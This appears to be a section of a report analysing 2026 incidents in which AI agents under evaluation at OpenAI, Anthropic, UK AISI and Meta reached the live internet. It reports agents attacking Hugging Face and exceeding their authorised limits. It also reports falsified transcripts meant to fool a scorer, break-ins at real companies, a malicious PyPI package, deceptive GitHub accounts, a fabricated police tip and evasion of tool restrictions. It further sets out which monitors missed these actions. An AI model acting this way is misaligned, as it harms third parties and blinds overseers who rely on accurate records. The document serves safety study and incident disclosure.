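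OpenAI's technical report describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find or steal answers, but METR and Redwood concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of creating the main board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They hoped Hugging Face had records of other test runs that would show how to fool this check.

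OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack did not improve their scores.

METR and Redwood's explanation seems more likely for the attack itself, because agents that already had the flags had little reason to steal them. OpenAI's blog post of 26 August comes closer to their view, since it mentions both the search for answers and the attempts to fool the scorer. The motive affects which remedies would work, because removing published answers from the internet would not have stopped agents looking for details of the scorer. Giving the agents a way to report that a task was impossible might have helped.

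The second disagreement is about the transcripts. OpenAI reports that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its scorers and monitors rely on. METR and Redwood found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. In one test, the transcript showed a harmless command, but the agent's software had run a different one.

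All the falsified entries that METR and Redwood found were small and obvious experiments, and the agents' preparations remained visible. The researchers could not rule out subtler changes they had missed. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer rather than people, and they made little effort to hide their reasoning, which a monitor could have read. But a monitor that trusts the record of a model's actions could miss an attack if the model can alter that record.

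The transcripts also show that many agents recognised they had gone beyond their task. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face with a leaked key was "arguably unauthorized" but continued anyway to get a solution. Another hesitated until a fellow agent told it in a message to go ahead, then treated that message as authorisation. A few agents refused to take part, but of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in.

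That figure describes agents already using a forbidden message board, not OpenAI's models in general. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and most are not in the data.

METR and Redwood's investigation had other limits. The researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. They caught it making errors and sometimes adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the researchers said that any removals important to their conclusions were disclosed in it.

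OpenAI also set the dates that METR and Redwood could study, a restriction Fortune (2026) pointed out. Those dates excluded the training incidents in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR and Redwood also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Readers therefore have only OpenAI's word for its retrospective tests and its account of the missed warnings.

### New rules for network access

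On 20 July OpenAI blocked all outbound connections from the research sandboxes and removed their access to Artifactory. It later restored some connections under stricter rules, which the August technical report describes.

OpenAI does not allow high-risk jobs any direct or indirect internet access. If a task requires web content, the job may use only an internal service that supplies cached pages. OpenAI decides case by case whether other research jobs may use this service, including to fetch live pages. Risky code must run in a separate virtual machine, with separate network limits on the machine and on the wider cluster.

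The explicit ban on indirect access addresses the main mistake in the earlier design. It will be harder to enforce than a ban on direct connections, because OpenAI has to check every service a container can contact and every service those services can contact. The cached service needs particular care, since agents used WebCache in May to change things on Hugging Face. Two independent sets of limits should help, because an agent that breaks through one still has to get past the other.

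OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new rules that require monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. Automated detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems that examine the model's reasoning and actions. The monitoring increases the computing needed to run the models it covers by about 20 per cent.

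OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a possible problem. For the most serious alerts, safety, security and research staff then have 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The default on 27 June was the reverse, and the run continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it.

The rule may still be too slow for some attacks. On 11 July the agents posted Hugging Face's login details on the message board 26 minutes after extracting its secrets. OpenAI's process could take an hour if both steps used their full time. It would work much better if OpenAI caught the agents earlier, for example when they first got online. In August OpenAI was also developing a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody answered an alert.

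OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the investigation and repairs. In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said it was still working towards its aspiration of full safety cases, the kind of structured argument that other high-risk industries use.

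### The pause and what has resumed

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Another reason to slow down was that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

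The table shows how OpenAI stopped and restarted its work.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Blocked ExploitGym and cut the research sandboxes' outbound connections |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack |
| By 18 August | Ended the two-week pause, but kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many Astra jobs on hold |
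| 28 August | Restarted the large run, while keeping some smaller experimental runs on hold |
| September | Released GPT-6 Astra |
| 23 October | Announced that it had moved training of its most advanced models offline |

OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. But a different internal model from the same family took part in the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI notes that the two models had different later training, which strongly shapes a model's behaviour. Their shared family still gave OpenAI good reason to examine Astra closely before restarting work on it.

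Astra's internal controls are stricter than those for earlier models. On 7 August OpenAI began requiring monitoring whenever Astra used tools, even outside training and evaluation. According to OpenAI's safety overview for the release, the company also encrypts saved versions of the model and can block internal use if an alignment test goes badly.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports tests based on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted decoy targets in the surrounding infrastructure. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra solved some tasks legitimately, so it had not simply refused to try.

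This is a large improvement on the behaviour that caused the incident. But OpenAI designed the test after studying that behaviour, and ran it in a simulated environment. A model could do well on the test and still misbehave in a situation OpenAI had not anticipated, particularly over a longer period or among hundreds of other agents. OpenAI described better training as only one layer of protection and kept the monitoring in place.

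In October OpenAI tightened the access rules again. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company's most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training. They would use a stored version of the web instead, according to *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026). The change came nearly five years after WebGPT's developers warned that more capable models would need stronger evidence of safety to have web access, even during training.

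A stored copy protects outside websites better than a live service with filters, provided the copy has no hidden connection to the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack the new boundaries. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. It is much better to find these weaknesses in testing than after an attack, but they also show that the first version of the stronger design was not secure enough.

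OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses involving tools because it concluded that isolated environments alone cannot contain highly capable models. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

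## Internet access in cyber evaluations, 2026: Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, Anthropic searched its own hacking tests for similar cases. It found three in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. A mistake in the set-up had left the test environment open to the internet, so Claude had not needed to escape from it.

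Days later, an agent at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tried to trick a real programmer into accepting malicious code. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. It had accepted the risks of doing so for weaker models and continued to accept them for stronger ones. Anthropic had not weighed those risks because it believed its tests had no internet access.

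### The connection nobody had checked

The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, a security testing company, built the environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) explains that outside partners offer more varied tests than Anthropic could build alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block hacking, but they still had their safety training.

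Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack. Anthropic blamed the open connection on a misunderstanding with Irregular. Either company could have found the problem by testing the connection before the runs or monitoring the runs as they happened.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day, and had identified the three incidents by 24 July. The review covered 141,006 runs, and the incidents occurred in six of them. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed anything.

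This first search missed a fourth incident. Anthropic had used AI agents to search quickly, and they overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found those runs in August while collecting records for METR, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which it published on 9 September 2026. The incident had happened in January, about seven months earlier.

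Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, including records from reinforcement learning and from many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million records for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. However, the result depends on Claude's judgement, and a different Claude-based monitor missed one of the four when Anthropic tested it.

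### How the models treated real targets

Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. The models left their intended targets for different reasons, and only one stopped after recognising that it was attacking a real company.

| Model | Why it left the intended target | How it interpreted signs of a real target | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its target, and the command for giving up did not work | It assumed the systems belonged to the exercise | It used up its token budget |
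| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | It could not find the flag, then came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | It recognised the company as real but carried on | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It tried to reach the target through a public software registry | It explained the signs as part of a simulation | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | It decided that the internet was a replica, and later recognised a real company | It stopped by itself |

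In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target before it found the real company. It then downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted an account.

Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, because it expected the fictional company to install it. The package ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of the systems leaked login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter the live database of the company that owned it. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour.

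Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026, which was correct. When security scanners installed the package, the model assumed they were scripted actors in the exercise.

The internal research model considered the question at much greater length but concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one before it recognised a real company and stopped.

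### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

On 30 July Anthropic called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had told the models they had no internet access, so they had some reason to think everything they found was simulated. Anthropic was also encouraged that its newest model had stopped without prompting.

By 9 September Anthropic had concluded that the models were also at fault, for biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on) and recklessness (being willing to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm). Anthropic acknowledged that in July it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

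That was a mistake because, as one experiment shows, Mythos 5 could recognise a real system but rarely did so while it was pursuing the flag. Anthropic took the results that Mythos 5 had received from its tools and showed them, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged that 79 per cent probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified such evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1 per cent of its actions.

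Anthropic also used resampling, in which it restarted a model from a chosen point in the record, changed what the model had just read, and watched what it did next. In replays starting just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, Anthropic added signs that the network was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent.

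Mythos 5 abandoned its original plan only when the results included an explicit statement that the server was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 per cent of replays.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, responded mainly to evidence about whether it had permission. It already accepted that the company was real, so an official record of the company's website made almost no difference, and it still took some action against the site in about two-thirds of replays. A notice that access was not permitted reduced that share to about 23 per cent, and most of the remaining actions only read data. A direct message forbidding access stopped it every time. Opus 4.7 seems to have assumed that it had permission, and it almost never checked.

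Anthropic found that a reminder of the task's limits worked well at first, but its effect faded quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 per cent when three of its own turns came in between. The other two models Anthropic studied in depth showed the same pattern.

The resampling also weakened the encouraging result from July. When Anthropic replayed the moment at which the internal research model had recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If each further set of ten actions offered the same independent chance, the probability of stopping within 100 actions would be

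1 − (1 − 0.055)^10 ≈ 43%

Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent. A model that tends to stick with its earlier choice might never stop, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

The same model behaved much better when Anthropic added a command for reporting that the environment had failed and promised no penalty for using it. The model then gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times during the real incident, but its command for doing so was broken. A working command would probably have prevented at least that attack.

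This evidence is stronger on what the models did than on what they believed. Tools for interpreting Mythos 5's internal activity suggested that it sometimes had doubts it did not write down. However, those tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic considered the results inconclusive. The resampling experiments kept most of the earlier attack in the model's context, which may have encouraged it to continue.

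### A training decision that probably made Mythos 5 worse

Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning, but it identified its decision to drop some training tasks as a probable contributor. The tasks were meant to teach limits. One, for example, was impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic used these tasks to train the first of two versions of Mythos 5, but left them out for the second because it suspected that they made the model lazy and had little evidence that they helped.

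The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic's staff found it much more usable, so the company chose it for release. Anthropic now considers the removal a mistake. In a later experiment, the company started from a version of Mythos 5 saved midway through training and added a wider set of such tasks. The average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5 scored about 4.1.

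Most of Claude's training takes place in simulations, which may make it too quick to assume it is in one. In a small share of training runs, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts by noting that a website was fake. It was right about the website, but a model with that habit is dangerous when a test has an undisclosed connection to the internet.

### Newer models in a simulated version of the test

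Anthropic built a simulated version of the PyPI case in which the model could solve the task only by exceeding its permitted limits. An automated tester tried to draw out bad behaviour, and Anthropic counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1.

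These rates are useful for comparing models, but they don't predict how often the models would cause harm in ordinary use, because few ordinary tasks combine an order to hack something with no permitted way to succeed. The improvement between models is large, but about 30 per cent is still a poor result for Anthropic's more recently trained models.

A second test used ordinary programming and data tasks that a model could complete only by getting out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70 per cent, so the behaviour was not limited to Mythos 5 or to hacking tests.

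In the PyPI test, the newer models took severely harmful actions only after writing that they believed the environment was simulated, which it was. This makes the results harder to interpret, because a model that attacks only when it correctly identifies that nobody can be harmed is less worrying than one that invents a reason to attack. But Mythos 5 had also claimed to be in a simulation while on the real internet, so making that claim does not show that a model would behave well with real targets.

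### Which monitors would have caught the attacks

Anthropic ran several of its safeguards on the records of the three incidents it had studied in depth.

| Safeguard | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking classifiers from Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked the session | Would have blocked the session | Would have blocked the session |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Blocked 55% of actions | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 7% of actions |
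| Monitor that reads records after the event | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged the incident |
| The same monitor without the model's reasoning | Not given | Flagged about 50% of actions | Flagged nothing |

The hacking classifiers look best, but they would also have blocked the test itself, because they reacted to its opening instructions, which described a hacking exercise. To measure hacking skill, an evaluator therefore needs a monitor that can tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one, which is harder than detecting hacking. Auto mode's 7 per cent illustrates the difficulty, because the internal model's attack looked much like an ordinary exercise.

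The monitor that reviewed the actions afterwards concluded from Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half of the actions. For the internal research model, removing the reasoning made the monitor flag less, because it had relied on the model's admission that it had caused harm. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught all three incidents.

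Anthropic reports that the real-time monitors it built after the incidents catch these behaviours reliably, but it gives no detection rate. The monitors are the most relevant safeguard because they can stop a run before damage occurs.

### Deliberate access at the AI Security Institute

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes a comparison of two simulated networks. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs, of which 43 used Mythos 5 and 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but the agents could contact the open internet. AISI allowed this so that they could download tools and work under conditions matching those of a capable human attacker. It also switched off the developers' hacking classifiers.

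Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about one in five of its runs, a far higher rate than in Anthropic's review. The rates are not directly comparable, because Anthropic does not say how many of its 141,006 runs had an open internet connection.

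In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then searched GitHub for software that its target might use and chose a real project unrelated to the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model created an account, submitted malicious code and emailed the developer to urge them to approve it.

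When an outsider warned publicly that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 denied it. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison, Mythos 5 used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and timed the message so the two accounts would not appear coordinated. The project never accepted the code. Mythos 5 continued until it reached its token limit.

One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused its accounts and files. OpenAI's agents had cooperated through an internal package service, but these agents used a public website, so running them in separate sandboxes did not prevent cooperation.

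AISI investigated and found no resulting real-world harm. It attributes much of this to human caution and acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided. For example, a member of the public opened the suspicious code in an isolated environment built for that purpose.

The activity began on 25 July, and AISI detected it on 28 July, when a security alert showed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. Staff stopped every run within about an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, so the activity might have lasted longer if the agent had not used Tor.

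Faulty instructions contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, the prompt prohibited access to a part of the network that the intended solution required. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of ten runs with this error. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions, so fixing the tasks would not have been enough to prevent it. AISI had also not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or using the open internet against them, because it was unclear whether models with alignment training needed such instructions.

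### The risk judgement AISI did not revisit

AISI had considered the risk of internet access and found it acceptable for earlier models, but admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Its experience shows how an organisation can fail to follow the WebGPT developers' principle, that stronger models need stronger evidence of safety, without deciding to reject it. Internet access had become standard in this kind of test, so AISI could give it to a much stronger model without making a new decision.

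Under AISI's new rule, staff must justify internet access, which was previously the default. AISI is also adding finer network controls, which it already used in its other evaluations, and monitors that can block an action during a run. It now checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Anthropic says that by 23 October, internet access was no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests.

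The rule requires the person who wants access to justify it, and should prompt a new decision when a new model arrives. Its effect will depend on what AISI accepts as a justification, and the incident report gives no criteria. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported in August that AISI had also scanned around 40,000 records of past evaluations for older cases.

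### Realism and containment

Evaluators want realistic tests so they don't underestimate what a model can do. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that simple capture-the-flag challenges lacked realism and complexity and poorly represented the monitoring an attacker would face. AISI therefore built larger simulated networks with several operating systems and defensive tools.

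That work also suggests that much of the realism can come from the simulated network. The flag is inside that network, so a model should not need to affect anyone outside to show that it can find it. Live access mainly adds tools and reference material, which evaluators can often install or copy beforehand. Evaluators who do this would miss some of what a model could do by improvising. A package service also needs its own careful isolation, as OpenAI discovered.

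Live internet access can also spoil the measurement, because a model might find a published solution or spend hours attacking the wrong target. AISI's most serious run lasted more than 34 hours, and much of Mythos 5's effort revealed little about whether it could break into the simulated network.

The better argument for live access is that a model may behave differently when it suspects a simulation. Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses of the AISI incident on 23 October, and both found that newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thought better training might be part of the reason, while AISI could not rule out that the newer models had recognised the test. A simulation cannot fully settle that disagreement, because the models might recognise it too.

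In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's evaluation as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its human targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed the same problem to a lesser degree.

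Anthropic had suggested that its false statement about internet access helped to mislead Claude. But AISI had deliberately provided access, and Mythos 5 still argued that real people were part of the test. The false statement may have made Anthropic's incidents worse, but it cannot explain the whole pattern. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in one.

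Live tests on strangers would give more certain evidence, but the strangers have not consented. The developer on GitHub bore a risk so that AISI could measure a model. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no hacking classifiers attacked real targets. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

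These cases support keeping hacking evaluations offline by default. An exception might make sense for a question that no simulation can answer, if the evaluator limits which sites the model can contact and can stop the model immediately.

### Anthropic's conditions for partners

Anthropic paused outside hacking evaluations of its unreleased models after the July incidents. On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had resumed them and had asked every organisation testing such models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

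- The sandbox has no internet access by default and can contact only the service that runs the model. The evaluator confirms this before every evaluation.
- Before the test, the model itself looks for ways out of the sandbox under close human supervision. It must stop and report if it succeeds.
- The evaluator checks that the task has a solution.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are allowed. It gives limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment.
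- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, alerts a person if the model goes out of bounds, and ends the run.

If an evaluation needs internet access, Anthropic works with the partner to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes wrong. Anthropic follows the same practices in its own tests.

These conditions address the main failures in both cases. Stating limits as instructions is an especially easy improvement. An instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured, whereas a false claim gives the model a reason to doubt what it finds. But Anthropic's experiments suggest a model may lose track of an instruction during a run of nearly 2,000 actions, so repeating the limits or enforcing them in the network would be safer than stating them once at the start.

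Having the model search for weaknesses could expose the kind of flaw that OpenAI's agents used. But the conditions are voluntary commitments, and Anthropic does not say how it checks that partners keep them or how reliable detection must be before it allows internet access.

The incidents also seem to have reduced outside testing. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported in September that AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Weak containment at an evaluator can therefore leave the public with less independent evidence about a new model.

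### Meta and the shared testing partner

Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reports that an error by Meta's testing partner gave a model unintended internet access. The partner was again Irregular, and the model was Muse Spark 1.1. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that the model also changed the hacked company's internal systems. Meta did not name the company.

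Two days later, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked in a letter how Meta contained its models and who could authorise weaker safeguards during a test. The second question applies to every developer discussed here. Switching off a model's classifiers is a decision about access, because it changes what the model can do with any connection it finds.

OpenAI and Google also had incidents in tests that Irregular ran. In OpenAI's case, a fictional target shared its name with a real website, as in one of Anthropic's incidents. According to a September news report quoted by Willison, Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May and ended each intrusion after determining that the company was real. Google knew about this in July but did not disclose it until a newspaper asked, because it did not consider it serious enough. The public list of incidents therefore depends partly on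 which developers searched their records and what each thought worth reporting.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the shared partner makes this a supply-chain problem for evaluations. This explains the open connections and is a good reason for developers to inspect a partner's environment themselves. It does not explain why Gemini stopped while Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 carried on, or why AISI had an incident that involved no network error.

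### METR's review

Anthropic has agreed to let METR independently investigate its four incidents. The agreement covers records from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information. Its initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. AISI also planned to have METR review its case.

METR does not appear to have published findings on either by early December 2026. Its August investigation concerned OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. METR (2026) also reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Until METR reports on Anthropic's incidents, the explanation of what went wrong in the models is based mostly on Anthropic's own experiments, although AISI independently found the same pattern of invalid reasoning in Mythos 5.

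## Anthropic's October 2026 decision to cut live internet from internal evaluations

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had misused real websites, in many cases during ordinary browsing and research tasks. These cases were milder than the summer's incidents, in which the models had been told to hack something. Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

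Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four categories: Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, got around a token or fee requirement that protected data, or used link-shortening services to get past limits in its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It left most of the organisations unnamed and limited the detail, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

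### How Anthropic found the cases

Most of the cases came from the review that Anthropic began in July. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic widened the review beyond hacking tests to include tests that deliberately allow internet access so that Anthropic can grade Claude on real-world tasks. Anthropic looked for less severe cases only after it had found no others as severe as those from the summer.

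Looking for the worst cases first made sense. But a search for break-ins can miss smaller incidents, such as a form that Claude should not have submitted, so the people affected by those incidents waited longer to hear about them.

Rijo points out that Anthropic investigated itself and that its account contains no independent verification. The company also did not say how many incidents it found, how many records it reviewed or in what share of runs Claude behaved this way, so outsiders cannot tell whether Claude does this once in a thousand runs or once in ten million. In October Anthropic was still checking a much larger pool of lower-risk records, its staff's use of Claude, and the reinforcement learning environments in which Claude has internet access. It said it would report any new cases.

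### Four kinds of workaround

The first category is the closest to the summer's break-ins. Claude exploited a software flaw on a university's server, which let it run commands there. Someone who can run commands on a server may be able to read or change far more than the site offers its visitors. Anthropic called the flaw "basic", so the case is little evidence of Claude's hacking skill. It is more revealing about Claude's judgement, because a request to find something online does not normally include permission to take control of the computer that holds it.

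The second category covers forms. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes a case in which Claude submitted forms to an unnamed government website when it should have stopped before the last step. A test of form-filling is useful only if the model works through a realistic form, but on a live site one extra click can submit a real application or report. This category also includes the best-known case, a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

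In the third category, Claude reached data that a site had restricted to people who had paid or who held a token, a piece of text that the site issues as proof of permission. Rijo reports that Claude reused access tokens and, in another case, queried a state agency's database without paying its fee. The fee was probably small, but Claude met a restriction and found a way around it. That is more troubling than what ChatGPT did in 2023, when OpenAI's browser reproduced paywalled articles that users had asked for.

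The fourth category concerns a limit that Anthropic itself had set. A link shortener replaces a long web address with a short one that forwards visitors to the original, so a tool that checks only the short address may send a request to a site its rules do not allow. The operator of one shortener, da.gd, contacted Anthropic about the traffic or its consequences. Anthropic identifies only two affected organisations in its account, and da.gd is one of them.

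Anthropic said these cases had "minimal real-world impact" and considered them much less severe than the summer's incidents. That seems fair as a description of the damage. But in most of the cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, as models also did when they attacked real companies. The restrictions this time were weaker and protected less.

As in the summer's incidents, training that rewards persistence is a likely cause. Unless training also penalises improper ways around an obstacle, a model is unlikely to learn to treat a refusal differently from a broken link. Anthropic's own explanation is compatible with this. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* that the company considers its alignment training still insufficient for skills such as search and computer use, which Anthropic sells.

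### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was working through randomly chosen webpages. Its job was to invent example tasks for each page and then perform them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was from PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police list unsolved homicides and ask the public for information.

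Claude submitted the form, saying it might have information about one of the murders listed on the site. Claude invented the information. The tip was marked as spam, and there is no sign that detectives acted on it.

Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the event and two days before Anthropic published its findings. The police made the case public themselves on 9 October. They called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and stressed that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) also emphasises that the police heard nothing for months.

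The complaint about the delay is justified, even though the tip did no known harm. A false lead in a murder case can waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person, and the police were better placed than Anthropic to check whether this one had. Anthropic's review started with hacking tests, so some of the 81 days probably passed before anyone at the company knew about the tip. The episode was therefore a failure of monitoring as well as communication, since someone watching the run could have withdrawn the tip the same day.

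The set-up made an accident of this kind fairly likely. The police website was selected at random, Claude itself came up with the task of submitting a tip, and the browser let it submit the form. Submitting a tip is an obvious example task for a page that asks for tips, and a model that treats the exercise as practice may not consider who will read the result. WebGPT avoided this problem in 2021 by having no command for submitting forms.

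The case also shows a gap in their principle that evidence of safety should become stronger as models become more capable. Haiku 4.5 was far from Anthropic's most capable model, and it needed no hacking skill to send the tip. A developer that checked only its strongest models would have missed the incident. For such harms, the number of unsupervised runs and the range of sites they can reach probably matter more than the model's ability.

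### What Anthropic switched off

The suspension covers live internet access in all of Anthropic's internal evaluations. It is broader than the company's August conditions for outside partners, which concerned only hacking evaluations.

Anthropic said the suspension did not cover its public products or its staff's everyday use of Claude. Claude could still act on live sites for customers, for example through the Chrome extension. The suspension also did not cover reinforcement learning, where Anthropic was still reviewing environments that had internet access. OpenAI, by contrast, took the training of its most advanced models offline two weeks later.

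Anthropic could reasonably treat products differently, because a customer usually has a purpose in mind, chooses the site and may notice a mistake, whereas an evaluation can run thousands of tasks that no one has a personal interest in. Products also have their own classifiers. But if Anthropic does not trust its monitoring enough to let Claude browse the live web in its own tests, customers may wonder why they should trust the safeguards on similar actions in their browsers. While the suspension lasts, Anthropic will learn how Claude treats live websites largely from real use, where mistakes affect real people.

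Anthropic will keep live internet access off until it has confirmed that its new monitoring tools reliably catch this behaviour.

The new tools have a harder task than the classifier Anthropic had described on 31 August, which checks whether a model is aggressively probing or trying to escape its test environment, or has unexpectedly got online. Anthropic said that when the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It would be well suited to the summer's hacking incidents, but it would have been much less likely to flag the Philadelphia incident, where internet access was expected and Claude used a public form in the ordinary way. To stop such a submission, a monitor has to detect that the form is real, the content is false and nobody asked Claude to send it.

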